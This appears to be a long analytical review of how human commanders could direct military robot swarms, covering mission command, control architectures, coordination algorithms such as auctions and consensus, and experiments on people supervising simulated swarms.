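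Suppose a commander orders a unit to secure an area so that aid convoys can get through. The explicit intent is the order and any explanation that comes with it. The implicit intent might include leaving the hospital's generator alone, or not frightening the drivers away. No commander could list every such expectation. Pigeau and McCann describe the possible solutions to a military problem as an infinite space, which principles of law, ethics and professional conduct reduce to a much smaller acceptable region. Subordinates who share these principles can look for acceptable solutions themselves. Otherwise, the commander has to spell out what they must not do, which can take a very long time because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones.

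People share explicit intent through dialogue and implicit intent through socialisation, the slow process of training and working together. Pigeau and McCann cite interviews in which Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph how much effort they spent making their intent clear during a twelve-month operation. Most drew high effort for the first four to six months and much less by the end. Pigeau and McCann attribute the decline to commanders' growing confidence that subordinates understood what they left unsaid. This is a hypothesis, and the graphs record what commanders remembered or estimated.

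Besides socialisation, subordinates need a comparable ability to reason about a new problem and enough commitment to make the effort. Pigeau and McCann warn that high commitment combined with little shared knowledge and low reasoning ability produces "dangerous common intent", in which overzealous subordinates are likely to find unacceptable solutions. They were writing about people, but the warning seems relevant to swarms, because robots persist at a task even without zeal, and simple ones may have very little information about its purpose.

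The same chapter discusses emergent behaviour, the undirected order of an ant colony or a flock of birds. Pigeau and McCann regard this as a real way to coordinate action, but they see a danger in relying on it, because evolution took up to millions of years to produce the patterns that work, and the species whose patterns failed have mostly left no trace. Their answer is that people, unlike birds, can reflect on their own behaviour, discuss a plan and agree on it before they act. Simple robots that react only to their neighbours cannot do this, so engineers would have to rely on design and testing to do what evolution did for the ants.

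### Mission command with machines as subordinates

In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, Massie (2016), a British air force officer then serving at US Air Force headquarters, argues that getting the benefits of autonomy requires a mission command relationship between people and machines. His premise is that autonomy means delegating a decision within set bounds. Commanders already do this with subordinates, who report back when they near a boundary, and in his view "the same logic is true for machine as for man".

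Massie equates command with high confidence and control with low confidence, so he does not propose trusting machines with everything. He arranges tasks on a scale from repetitive to unique, according to how much the task and its surroundings vary. An airliner's autopilot on a routine flight is near the repetitive end. People can be fairly certain of the outcome, so they trust the autopilot and need only command it and watch. At the unique end, the outcome is uncertain and trust is low, so people keep direct control. Flying instructors do much the same with a new student, giving exact instructions at first and fewer as the student improves.

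This is hard to reconcile with the argument for intent. Scharre would leave the method to the swarm because the battlefield changes too fast for a detailed plan. Massie argues that people will trust a machine least, and supervise it most, on a changing battlefield with a thinking enemy. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that a swarm needs the most supervision where the enemy is most likely to cut the communications link. Massie expects better training and software to loosen the restrictions gradually. But he deduced his framework without data on how confident anyone should be in a particular machine.

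Robert Bunker, a specialist in security and counterterrorism, is more sceptical. The abstract of his paper *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), which appears in Small Wars Journal, describes mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human C2". He writes that machines do not feel fear or camaraderie and do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. But he does not rule out a place for them in mission command. According to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, he called for "a full-on review" of how AI would operate under the doctrine.

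Bunker also assessed whether each principle of mission command could apply to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers based in Australia, report his verdicts and judge most of the principles more applicable than he did.

| Principle | Bunker: does it apply to machines? | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
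| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control" in debates about military robots. Their formula is "human command, AI-supported control". They concede that a machine cannot trust its commander, but they think the commander's confidence in a reliable machine can be enough.

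They support the new verdicts mainly with a fictional story about a robot ambulance, along with recent advances in AI. The story makes their idea clear, but it is weak evidence that a real robot would behave well, because they wrote the fictional one to do so. Risk acceptance is the one point on which both papers give an unqualified yes, and that answer is also doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues say machines suit risk acceptance because they can quantify risk, but calculating a danger is different from agreeing to bear it, and the people in the area bear most of it.

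### Filling the gaps in an order

If a short order is safe because the subordinate shares the commander's background, a machine without that background is a poor recipient for one. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines were not capable of semantic understanding, and that specialists disputed whether they would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Part of this is now out of date, because language models can turn a plainly worded order into a workable plan. However, the gaps that Pigeau and McCann describe are things the commander left unsaid. Filling them takes knowledge of the particular commander, unit and terrain, which skill with language does not supply.

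One reply is to state as much as possible explicitly. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* recommends that goals for a swarm be clear enough to have an objective interpretation, specify times, be measurable, and state whether they apply to single robots or to the whole group. For a surveillance swarm, that means giving the exact coordinates of the area and the type and quantity of information wanted. This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives up the brevity that made intent attractive. An officer who must put everything into measurable terms is again writing a detailed plan, though for the group rather than for each robot.

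Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine needs only a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent, not human understanding. Designers would shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander. The commander would train with the machine and hear it repeat the order back before it left.

In their story, a robot ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the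 soldier's life, and the commander approves the decision once contact returns.

The vehicle put the purpose of the order above one of its terms, as a good subordinate might, and most people would want an ambulance to do this. But the same rule would be alarming in armed robots. If a machine may relax its limits whenever it loses contact, an enemy can loosen them by jamming the radio. Designers can avoid this by making some limits absolute, such as a boundary that no drone may cross, but somebody has to decide beforehand which ones.

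The reply based on shared models is therefore strongest where the order has few gaps, as when a swarm looks for mines in an empty stretch of sea. Looking for a missile launcher in an inhabited valley requires much more implicit intent.

### Answering for an order, or refusing it

Mission command also assumes a subordinate who can object to an order, refuse it if it is unlawful, and answer later for what was done. This matters in Pigeau and McCann's theory because a person's capacity to command depends on competency, authority and responsibility. Superiors can list what a subordinate must answer for, but responsibility exists only when the subordinate accepts it.

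Pigeau and McCann call it "dangerous command" when someone has great authority but does not accept responsibility for it, and "ineffectual command" when someone accepts responsibility without having enough authority. Their example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda and felt intensely responsible for the mission but lacked the power to carry it out. They warn that automation could produce both at once, because the machine would have authority but could not accept responsibility, while the commander would still be responsible but have less authority than before.

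Defenders of command by intent reply that responsibility always stays with people. Gagnard says it stays with the commander. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of responsibility always exists because people make a series of decisions leading up to the use of any such system. They add that a military unit can hold its members to account through its existing rules and norms.

This identifies who should answer for the swarm's actions, but it does not restore the authority that the commander gave up. Verbruggen agrees that people must remain fully accountable for what their systems do, but asks whether it is just to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the weapon. Whether the law can put it there is a separate question. The practical remedy is to give commanders enough influence over the swarm to match their accountability, though this may not be possible with some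 swarms.

The replies barely cover refusal. Engineers can make software reject an order, such as one to fly into a forbidden zone, but only if they anticipated the case. A soldier can also refuse an order that nobody anticipated. In a platoon, one person's doubts may be enough to stop a mistake, whereas a hundred drones with identical software will probably all make it. Pigeau and McCann noticed a similar problem among people, and thought a unit of clones of its commander would coordinate very well but be prone to groupthink.

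### Whose intent the swarm carries

The officer who gives a swarm its orders may not be the person who most determines what it does. Verbruggen illustrates this with two existing air-defence systems, drawing on Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. Commanders using Aegis, which defends warships, write a specific doctrine before each new mission. It sets out possible modes of operation and limits on how the crew may use the system in particular situations. Someone must also insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile. Operators of Patriot, a land-based missile system, choose among several pre-programmed modes on a display and have much less freedom to adapt them to the mission. On this account, Aegis is meant to capture the mission commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers.

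The comparison also applies to swarms, though neither system is one. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have been developing "playbooks" of predefined tactics for a swarm's operator to choose from, and Verbruggen expected this to become the most common way to control swarms in battle. She objects that playbooks reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operator's, and that they leave little room to adapt when the situation changes. An officer who selects "search" from a menu decides that the drones will search, but an engineer may have decided years earlier how close they will fly to houses and what they will do when one of them finds something.

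A fair reply is that soldiers also learn drills that other people wrote, and nobody says that a platoon carries the intent of whoever wrote its manual. Pigeau and McCann add that every control structure is a human invention and that "algorithms do not set their own initial conditions". Since they think a person of any rank can command, an engineer who devises a new tactic for a swarm is arguably doing something close to commanding. But soldiers can depart from a drill when it makes no sense, and the officer who taught it can usually be contacted. The engineer probably knows nothing about the swarm's mission and is not in its chain of command.

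Designers could instead follow the example of Aegis and let commanders write new limits and priorities for each mission. Hepworth and colleagues want designers and military users to work closely together for much the same reason. Writing settings for each mission would put more of the commander's intent into the machine, but it would take time and expertise. Commanders would have to understand how each setting affects the whole group's behaviour, and Scharre warns that they will need training in realistic conditions to learn the limits of a swarm's automation, especially if its behaviour is emergent. Choosing from a menu of playbooks is far easier for an officer in a hurry, which is presumably why Verbruggen expected that approach to win.

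## What the human orders and what the algorithms decide

Whether an officer picks a tactic from a menu or writes new settings for each mission, the order has to reach the robots, and the robots have to work out which of them does what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate this process into three layers. *Command* is the orders people give, *control* is the route an order takes through the swarm (which they call the control architecture), and *coordination* is how the robots divide up the work and carry it out.

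Their account of the middle layer, control, is inconsistent. The breakdown in their executive summary treats control as a relationship between machines, while their fourth chapter also includes relationships between humans and machines. The fourth chapter is more accurate, because people design the route even if only machines use it afterwards. Someone who read only the breakdown could conclude that control does not concern the officer, although the architecture determines which robots the officer can reach.

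### Five kinds of order

The simplest orders are *low-level commands*, such as telling the swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around any it finds. Orders like this have worked in tests, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". If the programmer defines a red thing by colour alone, the swarm will surround any red fire engine it finds.

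With *higher-level intent*, the robots have to work out more themselves. At the scene of a fire, a person might tell them to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and clear a path for emergency vehicles. The robots then decide among themselves what securing a perimeter involves. In 2020 this was still a research aim, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought that conveying intent between human and robots was particularly hard in either direction.

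In *behaviour selection*, as with the Naval Postgraduate School's playbooks, the operator chooses from a library of behaviours stored on each robot. Switching behaviours during a mission is harder than loading one beforehand, because the operator has to recognise what the swarm is doing and get the new instruction to it at the right moment.

A group of robots can also *propose a plan* for a person to approve or reject, as in DARPA's CODE programme, though its manager did not consider it a swarm project. Or a person can *set limits* on where and when the robots operate and leave the rest to them. The US Air Force had to accept this for its Perdix microdrones, which needed a box of airspace because they had no individual flight plans to submit.

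An officer could use several of these methods at once, but would learn different things from each. An officer who approves a plan has seen what the robots are supposed to do, while one who only draws a box knows where they should stay but little about what they will do there.

All five spare the person from directing each robot. Andrew Ilachinski's study for CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, expresses the difference in effort in computer science notation. Looking after *n* robots one by one takes effort proportional to *n*, written O(*n*), while a single order to the whole group takes the same effort for any number of robots, written O(1). But managing robots whose movements depend on one another takes effort that grows faster than *n*. In one experiment, people steering robots that pushed a box together soon had little attention left for anything else.

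### Four routes through the swarm

In *centralised control*, one robot receives the order and gives every other robot its task. Losing that robot can cripple the swarm, so designers may arrange for another to take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This works only if the successor has the necessary equipment.

*Hierarchical control* spreads the risk among several "squad leaders", each of which passes instructions to its own squad. Passing them on takes longer as the group grows, so one expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that this arrangement suits small groups best.

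*Ensemble-level control* broadcasts the same order to every robot, and each decides how to act on it. The swarm has no leader to lose and can operate with little bandwidth, but its specific actions are hard to predict. In *behavioural control*, the order names a behaviour from the library that each robot carries. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to an army's standard operating procedures. People know roughly what to expect, except in situations that no procedure covers.

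These categories overlap. The behaviour library appears under both command and control, and an officer who broadcasts "search" to robots that each carry a library combines the last two architectures. The scheme is more useful for asking questions about a particular swarm than for sorting swarms into types.

The most extreme case of broadcasting involves robots too small to carry a computer, which must all receive the same signal. *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design* (2026) describes an earlier method that gave every robot the same extra velocity. The group could then move only as a rigid block, and its fixed safety margin kept it out of narrow corridors. The new method uses an *affine field*, whose value at position *p* is *Ap* + *b*. The term *b* is the same everywhere, but *Ap* varies with position, so robots in different places respond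 differently to one signal and the group can change shape as it moves.

Most research assumes larger robots that people can address. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists the usual ways of steering them: broadcasting commands, selecting a subgroup, tuning parameters and directly controlling designated leaders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's claim that individual robots cannot be directly controlled is therefore too strong. A drone with its own address and a working radio can receive an order to turn back. How the drones coordinate then determines whether the others fill the gap, follow the returning drone or carry on.

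### Four ways to divide the work

The best-known method is *leader–follower*. The followers may simply keep formation with the leader, or the leader may plan routes and assign tasks. With *consensus algorithms*, the robots exchange messages until they agree, by vote or auction.

A *utility function* is a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the robots choose the actions that lead to the highest score. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a NATO publication's example of a swarm that helps protect a ship from fast attack craft by minimising damage to the ship. If the formula counts only that damage, harm to a fishing boat does not affect which actions the robots choose.

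In *emergent coordination*, each robot reacts to what its neighbours do and sends no explicit messages. Some of the experts compared this to a jazz ensemble. Engineers know what each robot can do because they built it, but they find the group's behaviour extremely hard to predict.

A small auction shows how much an order can leave undecided. Suppose an officer tells three drones to search areas A, B and C. The table gives each drone's flight time in minutes.

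| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Drone 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Each drone bids its flight time for each area. The software accepts the lowest bid, removes that drone and area from the auction, and repeats. The lowest bid is drone 2's three minutes for A. The lowest remaining bid is drone 3's five minutes for B. That leaves drone 1 to fly nine minutes to C, for a total flight time of 17 minutes.

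The best of the six possible assignments sends drone 1 to A, drone 2 to C and drone 3 to B, and takes 15 minutes in total. The auction does not find this assignment because it accepts the three-minute bid immediately, which shortens the flight to A by one minute but lengthens the flight to C by three.

The officer gives the same order in both cases and chooses neither assignment. The 15-minute assignment gets a drone to the last area after six minutes instead of nine, but the first drone to reach A arrives a minute later. An officer who suspected that the missile launcher was in A might therefore prefer the auction's result. Whoever wrote the software chose to judge assignments by flight time, probably without this officer or this launcher in mind.

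Suppose drone 3 fails before take-off, and the software reruns the auction with one area per drone. Drone 2 goes to A, drone 1 goes to B, and no drone searches C. The flights take ten minutes in total. Sending drone 1 to A and drone 2 to C would take just as long but leave B unsearched. Which area goes unsearched is thus a by-product of the lowest-bid-first rule. A designer could let a drone take a second area when it finishes the first, or make the swarm report that it cannot complete the order. Without a report, the officer may believe that all three areas are clear.

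A lost message can have the same effect with all three drones flying. If drone 1 never receives drone 2's bids, it calculates that its own bid of four minutes is the best for A and goes there. Drone 2 also goes to A, drone 3 goes to B, and again no drone goes to C. A practical auction therefore needs a way to repeat or confirm messages.

### Steering a swarm through one drone

Drones can also use consensus to agree on a number, such as a common heading. A standard rule is

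x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

Here x_i(k) is the heading of drone *i* at step *k*, and the sum runs over the other drones that drone *i* receives signals from. The number ε sets how far each drone turns towards the others at each step.

For example, suppose three drones are all in contact with one another, their headings are 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and ε is 1/3. Each drone subtracts its own heading from each of the others', then adds a third of the sum of those differences to its heading. The first turns to 0 + (30 + 90)/3 = 40 degrees, the second to 30 + (−30 + 60)/3 = 40, and the third to 90 + (−90 − 60)/3 = 40. All three reach the average of their original headings in one step.

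If a person takes over the third drone and holds it at 90 degrees, the other two still turn to 40 degrees at the first step, but then go to 56.7, 67.8 and 75.2. Each step after the first removes a third of the remaining gap, so they come within five degrees of 90 at the seventh step. An operator who checks the drones after the first step will see two of them still 50 degrees short, and might reasonably think that the command has failed and send another. That can be a mistake, because badly timed commands can break up a flock, as CNA points out.

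The lag is much longer in a large swarm. Suppose a person holds one of 100 drones at a heading of 90 degrees, the other 99 all start 50 degrees away from that heading, and ε is 1/100. Each step removes only one per cent of the gap, so the other 99 need about 230 steps to come within five degrees. A designer could shorten the lag by adding leaders or giving the leader's heading more weight.

After the first step, the person can turn the two free drones together but cannot send one left and the other right. Both drones then have the same heading and apply the same rule to the same information, so their headings will always match, whatever the person does with the third drone.

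The rule also does not distinguish a human instruction from a fault. A drone with jammed steering, or one that an enemy had captured, would draw the others towards 90 degrees in the same way.

### Why the rules do not reveal the group's behaviour

With three drones, anyone can work out what the rules will produce. For swarms in general, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that there seems to be "no general method" that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour. They took this from the CNA study, which made the claim as of November 2016 and cited a 2013 review. Thomas (2019), in *Swarm Engineering*, also reported that there was no reliable way to direct individual drones so as to guarantee the whole swarm's behaviour. The claim is old for such a busy field, but more recent work has solved particular cases rather than the general problem.

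One reason is that the same rules can produce different behaviour. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known model of animal groups with three zones around each animal. An animal moves away from neighbours in the nearest zone, lines up with those in the middle zone and approaches those in the outer one. Depending on the sizes of the zones and how the animals start out, the group may mill about as a swarm, circle in a ring, or move in parallel in either of two ways. Someone who knew the rules, but not the zone sizes and starting positions, could not predict which of these would happen.

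Engineers usually face the harder problem of finding rules that produce the behaviour they want. According to CNA, the simplest and most common approach is trial and error, in which designers adjust the rules until the group does what they want. This can produce a good swarm, but the designers learn only how it behaves in the conditions they tried.

Computers can do some of the searching for control rules. In reinforcement learning, robots try actions and receive rewards for good results, but it is hard to divide a reward for something the group did. If a swarm of a hundred drones finds a launcher, the drone that spotted it may have succeeded only because another had ruled out the next valley. Evolutionary methods breed better controllers from earlier ones, with no guarantee of reaching a solution. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026)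 combines the two to train robots that navigate by sight. Both methods save designers a lot of work, but they do not explain why the resulting rules succeed, and designers struggle to account for every situation the robots might meet.

CNA also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem that no single strategy can suit every situation. According to the theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. CNA's conclusion is correct but matters less than it seems to, because those problems include vast numbers that nobody would ever want to solve. The theorem does not rule out a method that works well for both searching valleys and guarding perimeters.

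Some specialists think emergent behaviour is unpredictable in principle, while others told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that designers can control it, though with difficulty, by modelling it well. Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to settle. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) says that "emergence", like "swarm", has no clear definition.

### What researchers can now predict

One way round the problem is to stop following individual robots and predict how crowded each place will be. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, describe the density ρ of robots in each phase of a task, such as searching or returning, with the equation

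∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The left side is the rate at which the density changes at a given place. The first term on the right covers robots travelling with velocity *u*, for example towards a goal. The second covers robots spreading out from crowded places, at a rate that depends on *D*. The third, *R*, covers robots switching from one phase to another.

A robot cannot follow a density equation, so Jin and colleagues convert it into a velocity for each robot:

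v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ

The robot heads for its goal while drifting away from crowds. A neural network adjusts the settings based on what the robot senses. Jin and colleagues tried the method in simulation and on small laboratory robots called E-pucks, in tasks that included foraging and search and rescue.

This links individual rules to group behaviour more directly than trial and error does. But the two equations match exactly only in the limit of very many robots, and Jin and colleagues' proof that people can control the result holds only under certain conditions. The approach also loses information that an officer may need. *On Distributed Control of Continuum Swarms* (2026) explains that treating a swarm as a continuous substance means discarding the states of individual robots. An officer might learn that few drones are likely to pass over a village, but not what any of them will do there.

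*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) instead looks for settings that are sufficient to produce a desired behaviour, so that designers need not run a new simulation every time. So far the method covers very simple robots, with some preliminary checks on real ones.

Other researchers study *controllability*, or whether any input could bring the swarm to a desired state. In the heading example, a person steering one drone can turn the others to any common heading but cannot give them different ones. *Controlling the Swarm* (2026) tests how many leaders a controller needs to steer a swarm into a target range despite delays. The controller succeeded less than half the time with four or six leaders and every time with eight. With ten or twelve, the success rate fell and the cost rose.

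More direct control is therefore not always better, though the exact numbers are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for eight leaders runs from 0.89 to 1.00, which suggests only about thirty runs, and the best number of leaders would probably differ in another swarm.

### Checking a swarm while it flies

Verification means showing that a system satisfies an exactly stated requirement. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) had drones verify for themselves, in flight, that they would not collide.

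Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its GPS position and speed. It broadcasts the box to the others. If its box overlaps one it receives, it brakes and hovers until a person on the ground gives the all-clear. The boxes are deliberately too big, so a drone will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

Phillips and colleagues tested this outdoors in 140 individual drone flights, including six flights by swarms of eight. In the swarm tests, they interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same altitude, as a faulty controller might. The drones started towards it, detected the overlap and stopped without any collisions.

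This result is impressive, partly because few researchers try anything like it. Phillips and colleagues looked at 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent used more than three aircraft outdoors.

It also showed that each drone received, on average, only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have, a problem that a simulation with perfect radios would hide. A drone sends eight boxes in four seconds, so if losses were independent, another drone would miss all eight only about once in 1,500 times. But real losses are unlikely to be independent, because a drone that is out of range or jammed may miss every message and so get no warning. The drones' computers could in theory have checked nearly 4,000 aircraft, but the radio network would have failed with far fewer.

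The check covers only collisions. It works because "these boxes must not overlap" has an exact meaning that a small computer can test. A swarm could pass it and still search the wrong valley. Engineers could write similar checks for other exact limits, such as a boundary around a village, but not for a requirement that nobody has managed to state exactly.

### What each architecture gives up

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the four control architectures on five attributes and conclude that none is best on all five. The table follows their explanation of the ranking.

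| Attribute | What it means | Tends to be higher with | Tends to be lower with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The swarm carries on when robots or communications fail | Ensemble-level, behavioural | Centralised, hierarchical |
| Predictability | The operator can foresee how the swarm will interpret and carry out an order | Centralised, behavioural | Ensemble-level |
| Influence | The operator can step in and change what the swarm or a single robot does | Centralised, hierarchical | Ensemble-level, behavioural |
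| Speed | The swarm processes an order and acts on it quickly | Ensemble-level, behavioural | Centralised, hierarchical |
| Sophistication | The system or its parts are technologically advanced | Ensemble-level, behavioural | Centralised, hierarchical |

The two researchers produced this relative ranking themselves, without measuring any swarms. They devised the attributes for their study and assume that everything else, such as the swarm's size and surroundings, stays the same.

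The best choice depends on the mission. Resilience and speed may matter most in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more against a poorly protected target. Sophistication differs from the other qualities because an officer has reason to want it only for what it makes possible.

The ranking for speed is also doubtful. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reason that a broadcast order reaches every robot without passing through leaders. That is true, but the robots may then have to agree on what to do, which can take many rounds of messages. If a central robot can assign a hundred tasks in one round, it may well be faster than a hundred robots holding an auction. The comparison considers only architecture, although speed depends just as much on how the robots coordinate.

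The conflict between resilience and influence is harder to avoid. A swarm that keeps operating after losing contact with its leaders will probably also keep operating after losing contact with its operator. This is useful to a commander when an enemy is jamming the radio, but it also means the commander may be unable to call off an attack after discovering that the target is a school.

### A language for orders

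Engineers have long struggled to find a language for commanding swarms that is exact enough for machines and simple enough for officers. Beal (2012) wrote in *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* that an operator needs precise control over how a swarm carries out its mission but cannot achieve it by directing each vehicle.

Beal's solution was to command the swarm's shape. An order such as "spread out and advance 200 meters" was feasible at the time because vehicles only had to change their spacing and move, whereas it was unreasonable to expect them to understand "take that hill". Software would treat the swarm as a continuous sheet, denser where vehicles were close together. An officer could adjust a few properties of the sheet, such as its centre, density or proportions, without knowing how many vehicles it contained.

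The proposal had six levels. The vehicles were at the bottom, with the continuous sheet above them. The next two levels avoided collisions and sent vehicles away for fuel or repairs. The officer's manoeuvres were fifth, and the organisation of the human officers was at the top. Vehicles would obey an order only as far as their own safety and supplies allowed, so that an unattended swarm would not harm itself. This is sensible for expensive vehicles, but cheap, expendable ones might need different priorities.

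Beal also proposed a map on which an operator could select vehicles by area, by unit or one at a time. The operator could therefore command the swarm as a whole and still select a single vehicle when needed.

A simple geometric order can be clear to an officer and usable by the software on an empty map, yet lose its meaning on a real one. Beal pointed out that "form a triangle" makes no sense for boats in Boston Harbor if islands and peninsulas lie between the corners. Terms like "shortest path" and "boundary" still work there, because a path can go round an island. Beal demonstrated some manoeuvres with 100 simulated vehicles, but the paper was a proposal and did not test whether officers could use the language.

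Five years later, CNA described the same problem in orders that set goals and constraints for a whole swarm. The language of these orders had to be mathematical enough to produce unambiguous behaviour, yet simple enough for an operator who might know nothing about programming. One approach CNA listed was a software agent that would communicate and negotiate with the operator on the swarm's behalf.

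Language models can now do much of that translation, but many of the difficulties in this section would remain even if they did it perfectly. The order "Search areas A, B and C" was clear. The auction left C unsearched because there were too few drones and nobody had told the software which area mattered least. An officer could easily have added that to the order, but only if they knew the swarm might leave an area out.

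## Experiments with people supervising swarms

Researchers can put people in charge of a swarm to test whether they learn what it is likely to leave out, and whether they then give better orders. The swarm is nearly always simulated, and the people are mostly students or volunteers. Kolling and colleagues surveyed this work in 2015 and described four ways to influence a swarm: choosing a behaviour for it, changing the settings of its algorithm, changing its surroundings (for example with virtual beacons that the robots can sense), and steering a few robots as leaders. They thought researchers still knew little about which method suited which task.

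*A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management* (Hocraffer and Nam, 2017) pooled the research on interfaces for drone swarms. According to Ernst and colleagues, who work on displays for fighter pilots with escort drones, it covered 27 papers and recommended adapting the interface to the user and the mission. This is sensible, but it also means that results from one interface may not hold for another.

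### Whole-swarm orders and steering by hand

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, published in November 2026, provides the clearest recent comparison of steering a robot by hand with giving it higher-level commands. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. They could not direct the animals themselves, only a robot "sheepdog" that the animals fled from. In one condition, participants steered the dog with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward or stop, and software worked out its path.

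Participants penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also found the buttons less demanding. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how hard a task felt, their average score was 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick, on a 21-point scale.

The difference is large, but it reflects the quality of the built-in herding software as well as the benefit of giving high-level orders. The software tracked every animal and kept recalculating the best place for the dog to stand, while the people with joysticks had to herd skilfully themselves. A military swarm would also take orders itself, unlike the animals, so the dog is more like a leader robot than a commander's radio.

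Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, one because they liked "to have control over the agent at all times". Fourteen said their ideal controls would combine the two methods. Kolling and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this preference. Its participants did best when they combined letting the swarm spread out by itself with sending parts of it to chosen points.

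The kind of whole-swarm order also matters. In another experiment from the survey, novices used the same set of behaviours either by choosing one for the robots directly or by placing beacons that triggered it in any robot nearby. They did better at a foraging task when they chose directly. This result supports the playbooks that Verbruggen expected armed forces to adopt, at least where the operator has had little training. Kolling and colleagues suspected that beacons would need more training and better displays to work well.

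The survey reports that people steering a swarm through leaders had better control when the other robots could recognise the leader and follow it than when the leader looked like any other robot and only pulled the average its way, as the drone held at 90 degrees does in the heading example. When the sensors were bad enough, however, several unrecognised leaders worked better.

High-level orders do not always make the work feel easier. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing a team of robots with teleoperation and found almost identical overall workload, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. But people using the team interface tended to send the robots to search different areas, while the teleoperators often dealt with one robot at a time and left the others idle.

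An order to the whole swarm can also be low-level. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people continuously steered an entire simulated swarm as if it were one aircraft. They finished 19.4 per cent sooner when steering with upper-body movements than with a handheld transmitter. Using their bodies was more physically tiring, and the experiment detected no difference in accuracy or total workload. "Commanding the swarm as a whole" can therefore mean either stating a goal or steering continuously, and findings about one cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

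### When to leave the swarm alone

A swarm often needs time to settle after an order, as the drones averaging their headings did. If errors in sensing direction send the robots off at different angles, they drift apart until their headings match. Each new order restarts this process with new errors, so an operator who keeps correcting the swarm can break it up.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found very little. People could give the robots a heading, stop them, or switch on rules that kept each robot between 1.5 and 3 metres from its neighbours.

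Everyone did the task once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity (higher means a more closely linked swarm) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

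The delay made people wait to see what an order had done, so they gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence. But the same people found fewer targets with the delay than without it, so the experiment shows that waiting improved cohesion, but not that it improved the search. Participants who often switched on the spacing rules covered more ground, while those who seldom did got the robots to agree on a heading more often. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

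A companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, likewise reports two "equally successful" strategies. Three years later, Kolling and colleagues summarised this work in their survey by writing that people who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust, which is a stronger claim than the published results support.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, and found a way to calculate the best time to give an order. Software could therefore tell an operator when to wait. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people change a swarm's shape. They found that participants learned to approximate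 the best timing, and that a display of the values the robots were converging on could help.

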